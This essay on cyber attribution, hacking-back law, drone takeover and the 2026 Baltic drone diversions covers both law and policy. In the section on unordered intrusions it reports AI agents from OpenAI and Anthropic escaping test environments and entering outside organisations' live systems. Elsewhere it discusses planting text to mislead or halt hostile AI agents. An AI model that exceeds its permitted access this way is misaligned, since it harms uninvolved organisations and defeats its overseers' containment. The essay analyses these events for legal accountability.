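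The British and American investigators separated the two groups by checking who had connected to the infected machines and in what order. In some cases the software had been installed from an internet address associated with the Iranians and accessed later from one associated with Turla. The agencies also judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using their tools. Without that judgement, the shared tools could easily have looked like evidence of an alliance between Russia and Iran.

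Microsoft and the network company Lumen reported in December 2024 that Turla had done the same thing to a Pakistani espionage group. Starting in late 2022, Turla got into 33 of the group's control servers. It used them to install its own malware on Afghan government networks and to collect material that the Pakistani hackers had stolen from targets in India. By the spring of 2023 it had moved from the servers into the Pakistani operators' own workstations. Counter-intrusion uses the same techniques, but Turla was using them to spy rather than to defend itself.

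Lumen uncovered the operation because it carries a large amount of internet traffic and could see the Pakistani group's servers exchanging data with addresses it already knew to be Turla's. An Afghan official who had only an infected computer to examine would have seen a connection to a Pakistani server and had good reason to blame Pakistan.

Unlike Modal's customer, who was innocent, the hackers whose servers Turla used had attacked the same kinds of target themselves, so a victim who disabled those servers might have prevented some harm. But the victim would have punished Pakistani hackers for a Russian operation, and Turla could have continued through any of its own malware it had already installed.

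### False clues in Olympic Destroyer

Genuine Iranian and Pakistani systems could mislead Turla's victims, whereas the makers of Olympic Destroyer forged their evidence. This malware struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It knocked out Wi-Fi and took down the official website, which left some spectators unable to print their tickets. Security researchers soon found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, and published conflicting suggestions about who was responsible.

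The most precise clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program they build, listing the tool versions used. The record in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the record in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, so it looked almost like a fingerprint.

In March 2018 the Russian security company Kaspersky showed that the fingerprint was forged. According to the hidden record, the program was built with tools released in the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist then. Somebody had copied the record from Lazarus's malware into the new file. Any researcher with the file could repeat the check, which matters because readers might distrust a Russian company's finding that the trail to North Korea was false.

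The forgery undermined the case against North Korea but did not show who had built the malware. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, examined the attackers' infrastructure instead of their code. He traced the internet addresses behind a set of booby-trapped documents linked to the attack to a domain name that hackers had used against American state election systems in 2016. US prosecutors attributed those intrusions to Russian military intelligence in July 2018. In October 2020 they charged six of its officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

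Infrastructure is often better evidence than code of who is behind an attack, because code is easy to copy, while faking a history of servers and domain names requires planning much further ahead. Infrastructure can still mislead, as Turla's operations show, because a server with a long Iranian history may have a new Russian user.

The malware disrupted a ceremony at which athletes from the two Koreas had marched together under one flag. The charges came two years and eight months after the attack. Kaspersky exposed the forgery in only about a month, but during that month a South Korean official could have cited an exact technical match as grounds for retaliating against North Korea.

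## What the law allows

Computer crime laws forbid people to enter someone else's machine without permission, and they generally make no exception for victims of an attack. A company that takes over a computer in response to an attack may therefore be committing a crime, even if it has identified the right computer. Governments have made exceptions for their own police and armed forces, so whether a takeover is lawful depends largely on who carries it out.

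### Why victims may not hack back

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that its offences include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The act protects an attacker's computer as fully as a bank's. It exempts authorised investigations by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims, so it effectively prohibits traditional hacking back, according to *House Bill Would Allow “Hacking Back” in Defense of Private Networks*.

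A person commits the basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) warns that such laws may not distinguish defensive from offensive intrusion, which leaves a well-meaning defender hoping that prosecutors will choose not to charge them. The law firm adds that a criminal could pose as a defender.

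Someone fighting off a mugger can see the attacker, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know who is responsible. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, points out that the owner of an attacking computer may be another victim. He adds that a court is supposed to seek justice, whereas "the goal of a vigilante is expediency".

In 2017 Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act to relax the American ban on hacking back. It never got out of committee, according to Lawfare, and a later version from Graves and Josh Gottheimer did not become law either. The draft *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* offered a defence to prosecution, so a company that hacked back could still have faced charges and would have had to show that it met the bill's conditions. Within those conditions, it could have gone beyond its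 own network to identify attackers, monitor them and disrupt their operations.

The sponsors argued that companies needed more freedom to defend themselves. According to MIT Technology Review, they also said that some businesses were already practising a kind of digital vigilantism, and that the bill would clarify the law. Lawfare accepts that hacking back might reduce harm to victims and deter some intrusions, but weighs these benefits against the risks of mistaken attribution, damage to bystanders and escalation.

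The case for the bill is stronger for letting companies look inside a suspected attacker's computer than for letting them disrupt it. A company that traces its stolen files to a server and changes nothing there does limited harm, even if it is wrong about the owner. If it disables the server, it may shut down an innocent business. If the server was in another country, Congress also could not have protected the company from prosecution there.

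The Trump administration made a limited change to American policy in 2026. Its March cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The Record reported that an official then told European questioners, "That does not mean hack back." But on 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted American companies, under direct federal control, to conduct offensive operations against foreign criminal organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Trump Memo Lets Private Firms Hack Back at Cybercriminals* (2026).

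The National (2026) quotes a more modest reading by a security blogger named Graham, who thinks the memorandum only tells law enforcement agencies to list what they might let companies do. On either reading, participating companies work for the government, and a victim acting alone has no more right to hack back than before. A presidential memorandum cannot amend the CFAA, so the programme presumably relies on the act's exemption for authorised government work.

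A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let the president issue companies with letters of marque, the licences that once allowed private ships to attack a government's enemies. Schneier objects that governments no longer issue such letters at sea and should not revive them for computer networks.

### Text left on one's own server

According to Lawfare, the law usually separates what a company does on its own network, where it can lawfully monitor and block traffic, from hacking back, which typically means acting on someone else's network. Text planted for an AI agent falls on both sides of this boundary, because it sits on the defender's network but can affect an agent running on someone else's.

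No court appears to have decided whether planting text in a web page for a hostile agent to read counts as accessing the agent's machine. It probably does not if the text only misleads the agent or makes it refuse to continue, because the agent's own computer requests and downloads the page, and the defender gets nothing from that computer and sends it no commands.

A counterstrike like the one in Mantis gives the defender unauthorised access to the operator's computer, because the operator did not agree and an agent the defender has tricked cannot reasonably be said to agree on the operator's behalf. Under the wording of the UK law, it hardly matters where a planted command is stored, because the command can still cause someone else's computer to perform a function.

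Besides unauthorised access, the CFAA punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information or a command and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Its definition of damage includes making a program or data less available. A prosecutor could try to apply this to text that halts an agent, but the argument seems weak because the model stops for reasons its own developer built in. The argument would be much stronger against text that made an agent delete its operator's files.

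The 2017 bill would have allowed bait that identifies an intruder, provided the bait did not destroy data, impair a computer's operation or create a back door. CircleID saw little point in the provision, since harmless bait had not been a legal problem. The bill's conditions would allow a fake password but not a counterstrike. A tarpit is harder to classify, because the operator's computer keeps working normally while the agent wastes its owner's money.

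### Warrants, and Japan's law

American investigators enter other people's computers under court warrants, as the FBI did in its botnet operations. Since December 2016, a federal court rule has let a single judge approve remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, which makes nationwide clean-ups practical. In Britain, senior police officers can authorise some kinds of interference themselves. Under the *Police Act 1997*, interfering with property or radio signals is not unlawful if it is validly authorised.

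An American warrant carries no authority in another country. Japan's Active Cyber Defence Law, enacted on 16 May 2025 according to Baker McKenzie, will by contrast let the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, enter and disable foreign servers that attackers use as staging grounds. The police and military may also remove malicious software, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*.

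To find those servers, officials may analyse technical data about internet traffic, such as addresses, times and commands, but not the content of private messages. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* describes an independent commission that oversees the work and a companion bill that revises 18 laws, including those governing the police and the military. Officials normally need the commission's approval before they disable a server, but in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards.

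The powers start in stages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected the power to enter and disable computers to be ready by around the end of 2026, and the power to use communications data a year later. Baker McKenzie says the whole law will take effect by 2027.

Japan's commission does a similar job to an American judge, but it is a specialised body overseeing a few agencies, so much will depend on how often it refuses approval. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* raises serious questions about oversight, civil liberties and international repercussions. Even a strict commission can approve an operation only under Japanese law, and the country where the server is located may regard the operation as a break-in.

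### Who may seize a drone

American police who took over a drone used to risk breaking several federal laws. The Congressional Research Service lists laws against intercepting communications, interfering with satellites and seizing aircraft, as well as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from these laws in 2018, and trained state and local officers in December 2025.

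The current provision in the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, expressly allows these agencies to "seize or exercise control of" a drone. The armed forces have separate powers.

| Who | When they may take over a drone | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice and Homeland Security Departments | To enforce the law, protect the public or counter a credible threat to a protected site | Power ends on 30 September 2031 |
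| US state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies | To counter a credible threat to people, facilities or events | FBI-certified officers and approved equipment; power ends on 31 December 2031 |
| German Federal Police | To avert a danger that other measures would not avert, or only with much more difficulty | Means must be suitable |

Local officers face much tighter rules than the statute alone suggests. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), an agency must normally give the FBI 30 days' notice of an operation that might involve a takeover and submit a signed plan at least seven days before it. Officers must tell air traffic control within about five minutes of switching on their counter-drone system, and report within 48 hours of acting. Knowingly skipping such steps can bring a fine of up to $100,000. An officer certified only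 to detect drones may not take one over, even in an emergency.

These rules suit a stadium on match day, or a prison, which can get a standing plan for up to a year, but not a police force that unexpectedly finds a drone over a road accident. Few forces could act anyway, because the FBI's centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

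Local agencies also need permission to transmit. FCC (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, gives near-term authorisation for approved systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), the wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, has asked the regulator to reconsider, arguing that FCC staff departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming.

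Private companies have no authority under this provision, so a power station's owner has to call the police. Congress has asked officials whether the police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how to extend the authority to its owners.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, sets out section 39 of Germany's new Federal Police Act. The section lets officers use suitable means, including weapons, against an unmanned vehicle, its control unit or its control link, whether the vehicle is on land, on water or in the air. It does not mention taking command of the vehicle, but it appears to cover sending false orders over the control link.

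On 25 September 2026, Germany's parliament passed an act expanding federal police powers after a mishap in the July vote, and the upper house agreed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) lists signal blockers, electromagnetic pulses and firearms among the permitted means and quotes a law professor who calls them a last resort. German officers have less paperwork than American ones, but they must be able to explain why a milder measure, such as finding the pilot, would not have worked.

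### When nobody ordered the intrusion

All these rules assume that somebody decided to enter the machine, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed that intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic said a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected.

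No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion, according to Cohen and colleagues. They suggest that prosecutors could use a provision of the CFAA that covers recklessly caused damage. They argue that a company has disregarded a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet.

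This provision still requires the person to have accessed the computer *intentionally*. Recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Cohen and colleagues rely on the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread far more widely than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. But Morris wrote and released a program meant to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. In their other example, from 2021, a carmaker deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that caused unintended damage, and the court decided only that the owners had adequately alleged intent.

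The CFAA also lets victims sue for their losses, but they must show a violation of the act, so the same difficulty arises. Anthropic looks less exposed than OpenAI on this theory, because it apparently left its models connected by mistake. A presidential order of June 2026 tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove.

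Mishcon de Reya finds a similar gap in British law, because the basic offence requires intent. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of serious harm should be a crime. It also expects the next company to have more trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen such an intrusion. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on. The record could rebut a charge of recklessness, or prove it if the company ignored its own warnings.

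The European Commission can also act under the EU's AI Act, whether or not anyone intended to hack. It can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could argue that the act's research exemption covers its tests, but the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. A dispute could therefore depend on whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the agents escape.

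### One seized drone between two states

A government that takes over another state's machine may break international law even if its own courts have allowed it. The usual starting point for judging this is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre, applies similar rules to cyber operations. Neither is a treaty, but courts and governments often cite the Articles.

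A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a state's obligations to another state, but is lawful because the other state broke the law first and the aim is to make that state stop.

Suppose Northland, an invented country, repeatedly flies a surveillance drone into Southland's airspace to photograph a naval base, then withdraws it over international waters. If Southland takes control of the drone above the base, it probably does not need to justify this as a countermeasure, because a state controls its own airspace and Northland had no permission to be there. Over international waters, Northland has a right to fly the drone, so Southland needs a justification for taking control of it.

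Southland must first establish attribution, meaning that Northland's government is legally responsible for the flights. The government is responsible if its air force flew the drone or its officials directed a company to do so. It is not responsible merely because a hobbyist launched the drone from a Northland beach. If Southland gets attribution wrong, even by honest mistake, it owes reparation for the seizure.

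Before acting, Southland must also call on Northland to stop the flights, announce that it intends to act and offer to negotiate. The Articles let a state take urgent measures without that announcement if it would otherwise lose the chance to protect its rights, as may happen when a drone is about to fly home. Some governments read the duty more loosely. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that a state responding to covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice.

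A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve the use of force. Holding one surveillance drone seems proportionate to repeated flights over a naval base. Flying it into a Northland patrol boat would break both rules. Southland also may not seize the drone as punishment if Northland has permanently stopped the flights.

Takeover is easier to justify than destruction because it is easier to reverse. A state should, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume its normal obligations once the dispute ends. Southland can return an intact drone, but it can't undo what it learned by copying the drone's data. The data is probably what its intelligence service wants most, but a government that wants to rely on this justification has a reason not to copy it.

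The plea of necessity is an alternative when nobody knows who is responsible. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and a state that helped cause the danger cannot use the plea.

The photography flights would not justify a plea of necessity. If the same unmarked drone were carrying explosives toward a crowded ferry, Southland could plead necessity without identifying the drone's owner. The plea would fail if the ferry could escape by lawful means, even expensive ones. If Northland were behind the attack, Southland might also have a right of self-defence, which has its own rules.

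Necessity could also cover action against a hijacked server in a third country, because it doesn't require that country to have done anything wrong. Companies cannot invoke either doctrine on their own behalf, since both are available only to states.

### When a commandeered weapon hits civilians

In an armed conflict, each side may capture or destroy the other's military drones without meeting the conditions for countermeasures. A defender that takes over an armed drone and flies it into an enemy barracks has carried out an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The defender must therefore check that the target is lawful, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as it would with its own weapon.

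Legal responsibility is harder to assign when the defender diverts a weapon. Suppose false satellite signals push an armed drone away from a power station and it crashes into a block of flats, killing residents. There is a strong reason to hold the launching state responsible, because it sent a weapon towards a city that it knew would defend itself. But if it had aimed at a lawful military target far from any homes, it could argue that the defender caused the deaths. The defender could reply that it was trying to stop a weapon, much as if it had shot the drone down. Even if a diversion is not an "attack", Additional Protocol I still requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

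*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont et al., 2020) sets out how several states can share responsibility when each contributes to the same harm through its own wrongful act. This fits diversion well, but only if the defender did something wrong, such as ignoring a safer way to stop the drone.

Whether any individual is to blame is a separate question, which scholars have debated mainly in relation to autonomous weapons. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the people who program and deploy such weapons remain accountable. This suggests that an officer who orders a takeover would be accountable for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody may be fairly responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, and that using one is therefore wrong. The same problem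 would arise if a weapon kept choosing targets after a defender had partly taken it over, and the two armies could each blame the other.

Crootof (2016) proposes in *War Torts* that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime. This approach suits diverted drones better than searching for a guilty operator, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and operators rarely meet that standard when they don't know where a drone will land. However, if diverted weapons keep falling on the same suburb, commanders who continue to send them that way know the risk and have less of an excuse.

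## How diverting a machine can widen a conflict

In 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia repeatedly strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. None of these countries is fighting Russia, but all four belong to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Most officials there say that Russian jamming or spoofing sent the drones astray. If they are right, Russia's defence of its ports and refineries has moved the danger onto its neighbours.

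### The Baltic incidents of 2026

On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania, probably during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Lithuanian radar had not detected it. Two days later, one drone crashed in south-eastern Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, without disrupting the power supply. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński suggest in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) that both were heading for Ust-Luga, a Russian port close to the Estonian border. On 29 March two more drones came down near Kouvola in southern Finland. The Finnish prime minister said they might be stray Ukrainian drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026).

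The incident with the largest political effect did little physical damage. On 7 May several drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one hit an oil depot in Rēzekne. The depot was empty and nobody was hurt, but people in the town had seen the crash, and criticism of Latvia's air defences grew. The defence minister resigned, followed by the prime minister. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) says that domestic political grievances also reached a crisis point after the crash, so the crash probably triggered the resignations but was not their only cause.

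On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a Ukrainian attack drone over a lake in southern Estonia. It was the first time NATO had shot down a drone in Baltic airspace, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). Ukraine apologised to Estonia. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that the next day a suspected drone sent people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament. A day later, Latvia suspended trains in its eastern districts, and schools in its second-largest city kept children indoors.

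By then, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) had counted nine incidents in the three countries in all of 2025 and at least 15 in the first five months of 2026. The count includes some Russian drones, and the newspaper thinks it is too low.

The incidents continued after May. A French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace* (2026). Radio Svoboda reported that NATO fighters shot down another near the Latvian town of Balvi in August.

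On the night of 10–11 November at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that authorities in all three Baltic countries told people to take shelter, including in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000. There were no reports of injuries. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that dozens of suspected weather balloons also appeared that night. These may have made the drones harder to pick out.

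On 27 November Latvia sent up jets and an interceptor drone after another brief incursion. The military did not say where the intruder came from or whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

### Russia's accusations and threats

Russia says the Baltic states have opened their airspace to Ukraine. DFRLab traces the accusation to Mash, a Telegram channel with links to the Kremlin. On 26 March, the day after the Auvere crash, Mash published a map of supposed drone routes across Poland and the Baltic states. Russian state television repeated the story, and senior officials then used it to threaten a military response. On 10 April the three Baltic foreign ministers jointly denied ever allowing Ukrainian drone attacks from their territory or airspace.

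The threats became more specific. In April the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the three governments would have to "deal with the consequences" if they ignored Russia's warning, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia threatens Baltic states with 'consequences'* (2026). In May Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone crews were already at Latvian bases. Euromaidan Press reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, read this as a strong hint that Russia would strike the supposed launch sites and Latvian "decision-making centers". Latvia's envoy to the UN called similar Russian claims "pure fiction", The Star reports in *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026).

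In July a Russian deputy foreign minister warned that NATO membership would not spare Latvia the consequences of helping Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns Baltic states of opening territory for strikes on Russia* (2026). In September Zakharova promised a "devastating" response to hostile acts in the Baltic region. Joseph (2026) notes in *Russia threatens ‘devastating’ response amid Baltic tensions* that it was unclear what she was referring to, though a drone attack had started a fire at Ust-Luga earlier that day.

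DFRLab measured how far Russia's version had spread in languages other than Russian and Latvian. It found 795 online mentions of the March crash in Latvia in the week after it, and 2,496 of the crash in Rēzekne. About half of each set (51.8 and 45.6 per cent) came from Russian sources or was hostile to Ukraine or NATO. Some posts falsely claimed that a drone had hit a Latvian passenger train, drawing on an unrelated train fire two days before the Rēzekne crash. Russia's accusation did not reach mainstream audiences in NATO countries, but it spread more in Latin America and Africa.

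### Did Russia choose where the drones went?

On 31 March Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, cited intelligence that Russia had directed Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states and that every case had been "fully deliberate", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia deliberately directs Ukrainian drones into Baltic states, foreign ministry says* (2026). Lithuania has also accused Russia of steering the drones into NATO airspace.

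Estonian officials have given differing accounts. The foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in May that Russia was "directing" the drones. The defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the one over Estonia was "most likely" a Ukrainian drone that had gone astray after jamming, according to WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*. After an earlier crash in August 2025, an Estonian military intelligence chief said Russia was jamming to protect its important sites and was not targeting Estonia, TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* reports.

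The most direct challenge to Ukraine's account comes from Marek Kohv's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an article for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Kohv also blames Russian interference, but calls claims that Russia systematically takes over the drones "likely exaggerated" and thinks navigation errors are more plausible in most cases. Kohv points out that Ukraine has sent hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia and only a few have strayed. According to BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a BBC review found no definitive evidence for any explanation and added the drones' technical features as a possible cause.

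The low number of stray drones is good evidence that Russia does not steer every drone it interferes with, but it could still steer a few. The timing of the interference is little evidence either way. C4ISRNET reports that interference in the region rises whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets, which would happen whether Russia wanted to protect a port or to hit Latvia.

Some evidence on motive predates the 2026 crashes. Euromaidan Press' *Russia limits Baltic Sea provocations to protect oil shipments by shadow fleet* reports that in December 2025 the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service said Russia was routing its attack drones to make them less likely to stray into the Baltic states. If Russia was avoiding accidents with its own drones, it seems unlikely that it was trying to cause them with Ukraine's. But it may have changed its mind by March, after Ukraine had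 stepped up its attacks on Russian oil facilities.

Steering a spoofed drone deliberately requires guessing its target, which is easier for Russia than for most defenders when drones are approaching Ust-Luga or Primorsk. Russia could then choose a false shift that pushes them roughly west, over the sea or Estonia, instead of east towards its own towns. Hitting a particular chimney would take fine control that the Texas researchers found difficult even with their own drone, so the strike on the Auvere chimney was probably an accident, even if the drone's general direction was deliberate.

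Investigators could learn a lot from a recovered drone's position log, other satellite receivers in the area, and the pattern of crash sites.

| Evidence | The drone lost its satellite signal | One false signal covered the whole area | Russia steered the drone individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's position log | A gap, then an error that grows with distance | The same false position as other drones in the area | False positions that change in response to the drone's movements |
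| Ships and aircraft nearby | Also lose their position | Also show that false position | Unaffected, or show errors that make sense only for the drone |
| Crash sites | Scattered around the planned routes | Mostly displaced in a similar direction | Concentrated in places that suit Russia |

Reported crash sites may give a skewed picture, because a drone that comes down in Latvia makes the news, whereas one that comes down in a Russian forest may appear only in Russia's count of drones shot down. To find out whether an unusual share of the drones ended up in NATO countries, investigators would need Ukraine's records of every launch and planned route, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret during a war.

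Even complete technical records might not show what Russia intended. Russia could broadcast the same false signal over a port either to make drones land in Estonia or to protect the port, without caring where they landed. Only orders, intercepted conversations or testimony could establish which it was. In May Sybiha said that investigations of the Latvian crashes had confirmed Russian interference, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace* (2026). But Kohv's explanation also involves Russian interference, so confirming the interference does not show that Russia chose to send the drones to Latvia.

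On the public evidence, Kohv's explanation is the more likely one for most of the crashes, but it does not clear Russia of responsibility. Russian commanders have known since the end of March at the latest that armed drones were straying into neighbouring countries, and they have apparently accepted the harm to those countries.

### Why the wrong countries end up in the dispute

If Russian gunners shoot down a drone over Ust-Luga, the wreckage lands in Russia and no other country is involved. A diverted drone keeps flying with its warhead, and people in another country bear the risk. Diversion can therefore look cheaper to a defender than it is, because the defender saves an expensive missile while a neighbour pays for the shelters, the closed airport and the fighter patrols.

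The drone is also still recognisably Ukrainian when it lands. Investigators can identify its make from the wreckage within hours or days, but a false signal leaves no mark on the airframe. They therefore learn who built the drone first, and the reason it was there may stay in dispute for months. Turla, a group of Russian hackers, caused similar confusion by using Iranian servers. In the Baltic case, Ukraine admitted that the drones were its own and apologised to friendly governments for something it blames on Russia.

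Each side can then use the same wreck to support its own account, with Ukraine alleging Russian sabotage and Russia alleging Baltic complicity. Opposition politicians in Estonia have also used the incidents to attack the government. One conservative member of parliament demanded to know where the drone had entered Estonian airspace and what route it had taken. Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace* (2026) describes this as voicing the Russian interpretation. The question was still reasonable, and a government that keeps the answer secret makes the Russian account easier to believe.

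The response to a stray drone could then widen the conflict. Mart Helme, a former leader of Estonia's nationalist EKRE party, worried that Russia might start shooting the drones down itself, which would bring Russian missiles into Estonian airspace. On 27 November Konstantin Zatulin, a member of Russia's parliament who does not speak for the government, told the radio station Govorit Moskva that if the Baltic states did not secure their airspace, Russia would have to do it for them. NATO and Russian forces could then be firing at the same drone, each suspecting the other of aiming at something else.

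### How planners react to losing a drone

Research on how people respond to attacks on machines is somewhat reassuring. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a scenario in which a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three received the same scenario, except that the aircraft had a crew of four, all of whom died.

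None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. An officer on one of those three teams said that "the gloves are off". The drone teams proposed measures such as a public condemnation, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said, and players on the drone teams joked about the loss.

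Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

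Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that the games have limits. The players were American and mostly military, none were elected politicians, and no opposing team answered their moves. The players also worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke harsher responses.

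In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that restraint can also encourage attacks, because leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down. *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, summarises Lin-Greenberg's later view that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

### Do cyber operations escalate?

Studies of computer attacks have reached similar conclusions. Valeriano, Jensen and Maness (2018), in *Cyber Strategy*, found that cyber operations between rival states seldom led to serious escalation. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, surveyed Americans and found them less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with comparable effects.

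These findings are relevant to taking over a botnet's server or an attacker's computer. Such an operation usually injures nobody, and the victim can keep it quiet if retaliation seems unwise. But governments tend to choose cyber operations they expect the other side to tolerate, so past operations are weaker evidence of what would happen after a reckless one, such as one that shut down a hospital by mistake.

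### From destroyed machines to steered ones

Lin-Greenberg's players held back mainly because nobody had died and because they regarded a Predator as replaceable. Nobody would die if a defender took over a drone and landed it safely on its own territory either, but the drone would be harder to regard as replaceable because the defender would have the intact aircraft, including its data and technology. The drone teams mostly thought that Predator wreckage was not worth a raid, but one officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike. The United States responded more calmly when Iran displayed the RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011. It publicly asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

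A diversion into a third country is further from what the games tested. In the games, the country that lost the drone decided how to respond, and everyone knew who had fired. In the Baltic case, Ukraine has lost a drone it expected to lose anyway. Latvia or Estonia must make the difficult decision, and it may have casualties without being sure whether Russia meant to cause them.

If a diverted drone killed people in a Latvian town, the closest comparison would be the three teams that had lost a crew. All three wanted to strike back, but they had an obvious enemy. Latvia would have to choose between blaming Ukraine, a friendly country that built the drone, and blaming Russia, a nuclear power that might have sent it there by accident. That uncertainty could give Latvia's leaders a genuine reason to wait. It could also lead Russia to conclude that it can divert drones without consequences, and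 to continue until an incident is too serious for NATO to overlook.

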